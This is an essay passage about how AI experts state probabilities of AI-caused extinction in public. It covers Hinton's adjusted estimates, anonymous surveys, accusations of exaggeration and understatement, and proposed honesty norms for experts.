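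In *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, a page for Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen quotes Hinton as saying of his own estimate that "the number means nobody's got a clue what's going to happen", except that it is more than 1% and less than 99%. Hinton made a similar point about AI takeover on CBS, where he called the probability "very likely more than 1%" (Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). But at METR, he gave having no clue as his reason for saying 50%, and he lowered that to 10 to 20% because other people thought they did have a clue. The later explanation that Keen quotes leaves out this adjustment for other people's opinions.

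Hinton's warning not to take such figures too seriously has the same effect. Axios reports that he told CNN that anyone who gives them is making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling". The caveat is no doubt sincere, but by his own account at METR, his gut feeling was above 50%, and he reached 10 to 20% by correcting it. A viewer who hears "10 to 20%, but that's only my gut feeling" will put Hinton's own judgement at about a third of what he told METR. He may have changed his mind since 2024, but viewers can't tell, because he no longer gives both figures.

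If Hinton adjusts his estimate toward other experts' opinions, averaging his figure with theirs counts their opinions twice. With five other experts at 5%, the average of the six is 12.5% if Hinton reports his own estimate of 50%, but only 6.7% if he reports an adjusted 15%. News reports that list his number beside those of other well-known people make this mistake more likely.

The higher figure also circulates without the lower one. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote Hinton as saying that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. The quotation ends before he gives the lower figure he reaches after considering other people's opinions. They introduce it as his personal estimate, which partly indicates what kind of figure it is, but a reader would naturally take it as his settled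 view. They also correct Hinton's claim, earlier in the same recording, that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident of disaster, and say that five nines would be "an insane degree of confidence". Someone who adjusts his estimate in light of other people's needs to know what they really think, and Hinton was wrong about at least Yudkowsky's view.

### Named experts and anonymous surveys

If experts misstate their estimates in public, they might answer differently when their names aren't attached. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, publishes its results without names. In its 2022 survey of 738 researchers, 48% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer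 was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 14.4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a tournament it held in 2022. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%.

Famous people tend to give higher numbers than these. Axios lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. This may be because the people who get quoted differ from those who fill in surveys, rather than because people exaggerate when they speak under their own names. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 100 think the risk is 30% and 900 think it is 3%. If journalists quote only the worried ones, the quoted estimates will average 30%,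 while an anonymous survey of all 1,000 will have a median of 3% and a mean of 5.7%, even though nobody has misstated their view. The surveys have a selection problem too, since only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

Small changes in the question can also produce very different estimates. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped to develop a standard method of training chatbots, published estimates of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future by then. Depending on which figure they compared with a survey, readers might think he was downplaying the risk or exaggerating it.

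AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability of extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome specifically from humans' inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways the outcome could happen. If rewording a question can double the answer when it shouldn't raise it at all, a similar difference between a publicly stated probability and a survey result is no evidence of deceit.

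In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates depended heavily on the time span and the outcomes counted. The institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for long discussions. By the end, the median worried participant gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic about 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe declines in human well-being, the medians rose to about 40% and 30%.

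Researchers could properly test whether experts shade their estimates by sending the same question to a random sample and telling half of them, before they answer, that their names will appear beside their estimates. A difference between the halves would show how much publicity changes people's answers, although the researchers would have to follow up with those who refused to be named. Even then, the anonymous half might not answer truthfully. A respondent who wants the survey to produce an alarming headline can enter 60% when she believes 20%, and anonymity makes this safer.

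### Accusations of exaggeration

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took it for either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

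These two explanations conflict, because a blunder of this kind is a sincere remark that harms one's employer. The evidence for fear marketing is mostly the timing of the warning. A warning might attract investors by suggesting that the company's products are immensely powerful, but it might also put them off, and it helps politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, argue their case. The figures also weren't new, since Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

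Critics made this charge before the share offering. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to bring about rules that would burden their smaller competitors, and LeCun made much the same accusation against the heads of the leading AI companies. Hinton replied that his own case didn't fit this theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His reply defends him well, but it doesn't clear people who still run AI companies. A company may profit from a warning that its staff believe, and the accusation against those who run the companies remains possible but unproved, as it was for Sagan.

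Hubinger's post shows another way a sincere figure can mislead. Axios observes that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people would hear it the way they would hear that one flight in ten will crash. A researcher who knows this should explain what her number is based on and whether she would bet on it. If she deliberately omits the explanation because the number alone is more frightening, she is paltering, even though 10% is her credence.

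### Accusations of understatement

Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour made the opposite charge in an October 2023 essay, "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They had talked about pausing AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They reported that too many of these people privately thought it would be best to stop, but publicly asked only for milder measures because they feared not being taken seriously. People who did this avoided outright falsehoods and thought of themselves as realists.

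Leahy and Alfour call this lying. They define lying as hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever one's intentions. Their definition is much broader than the traditional one. A researcher who thinks the risk is 50% and tells a minister only that it "deserves attention" doesn't lie in the traditional sense, but he does mislead her if he expects her to conclude that he is mildly concerned. Whether or not this counts as lying, it is a misstatement. A researcher who says "50%" and then asks for the mildest law he thinks Parliament would pass has not made a misstatement, since a proposal is not a report of what he believes.

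Their evidence comes largely from private conversations, which readers can't check, so a public example from the same year, 2023, is more useful. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this to him, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry could do significant harm to the world, but didn't mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

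Altman gave no probability at the hearing, so he didn't misstate one. But he let a senator's mistaken guess stand until another witness intervened, and the senators came away with a milder impression of his worries than the statement he later signed would have given them. He may only have been answering the question as it was asked, but if he knew the senator had misread him, he could easily have said so.

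Nobody making either accusation seems to have produced an email, memo or sworn testimony from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI executive or researcher gives a private probability that contradicts a public one. Such a document would be evidence of what that person privately believed, as Fauci's email to Burwell was in the dispute about masks. The closest evidence is still Hinton's remark to METR, which he made in public. We can infer little from this absence about how often experts shade their estimates, because people seldom write their probabilities down and rarely have to hand over their messages.

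### How silence can spread

Leahy and Alfour also argue that cautious experts make it harder for everyone else to be honest. If most worried researchers sound calm, the few who say what they think look like cranks. This can mislead the researchers themselves. Suppose ten of them each reach 50% from their own reasoning, but each believes the other nine are at 5%. If each gives her own view 22% of the weight, as Hinton might have done, all ten will say 15%. Each then hears the other nine say 15%, which seems to confirm that she is unusually gloomy. If she raises her estimate of the others' views to 15% and repeats the calculation, she still gets only about 23%.

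The problem is hard to notice because none of the ten has lied. Each has modestly deferred to people who were deferring to her. If they had all shared their independent impressions, they would have discovered that they agreed.

### Rules for honest experts

Yudkowsky proposed a rule for hard cases in a 2018 essay, "Meta-Honesty". He argues that honesty requires more than avoiding literally false statements, because a clever speaker can deceive people with true sentences. He also thinks some lies are right, such as lying to soldiers about a refugee in the attic. He proposes that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person would be in daily life, and completely honest if someone sincerely asks when they would lie. The questioner must not use such questions to find out what the other person is hiding.

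Under the rule, interviewers can ask an expert, "Would you ever give the public a lower figure than you believe, and when?", which is a better question than "Is that your real number?" An expert who follows the rule has to say so if he would understate his number to prevent panic. People will then discount his reassurances, just as they would discount the figures of epidemiologists whom the law allowed to exaggerate. So an expert who wants people to believe his figures has a strong reason to adopt a policy of never misstating them. The rule's weakness is that an expert who is willing to lie about his number may also lie about when he lies, and nobody can check either answer.

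Soares argued for openness on more practical grounds in his June 2025 essay "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He wants people to state their beliefs about the danger loudly and often, even if they work in policy, where the temptation to sound moderate is greatest. He says listeners will think a speaker's fear is shameful if the speaker treats it that way, and are more likely to take it seriously if it is presented as a sensible concern that many leading scientists share. He supports this with his own experience, including endorsements he and Yudkowsky received for their book from people they hadn't expected to win over.

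This is thin evidence, because people who dislike a book don't usually endorse it. In his 2023 interview with the Associated Press, Bengio was more doubtful that saying "We're doomed" would help. Soares may well be right about embarrassment, but the case for honesty shouldn't depend on it. If experiments found that ministers respond better to an estimate of 10% stated diffidently than to one of 50% stated confidently, an expert who had been honest only because honesty persuades would have a reason to stop being honest.

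No prominent participant in the debate seems to have openly defended giving the public a false probability. The closest thing to a defense is the reasoning that Leahy and Alfour attribute to their colleagues, who wanted modest proposals to keep getting a hearing but would not tell outright lies. Sidgwick would have expected few open defenses, since he thought that people who believe in useful deception should mostly keep that belief to themselves.

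Yudkowsky and Soares, in criticizing the habit of trading single probability estimates, argue that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. If they are right, an expert who believes the probability is 10% gains nothing by saying 30%, because both figures justify the same response. An expert who believes it is 50% has equally little reason to fear that 15% would be too mild. Experts would do better to explain why a small probability of losing everything is enough to justify a shutdown. Many people reject that conclusion because they weigh the benefits of AI against the risk, and some of them might change their minds at 30%, so experts may still be tempted to exaggerate.

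They also object that a single probability leaves out how much the speaker thinks people can change the outcome. Suppose one expert believes the chance of catastrophe is 50% whatever governments decide. Another believes it is 95% if companies continue and 5% if governments stop them, and thinks the two are equally likely, so her overall estimate is also 50%. The second expert's view gives a minister an overwhelming reason to act, while the first expert's gives none. If the experts say only "50%", both report their credences truthfully, but the minister doesn't learn that her decision could matter.
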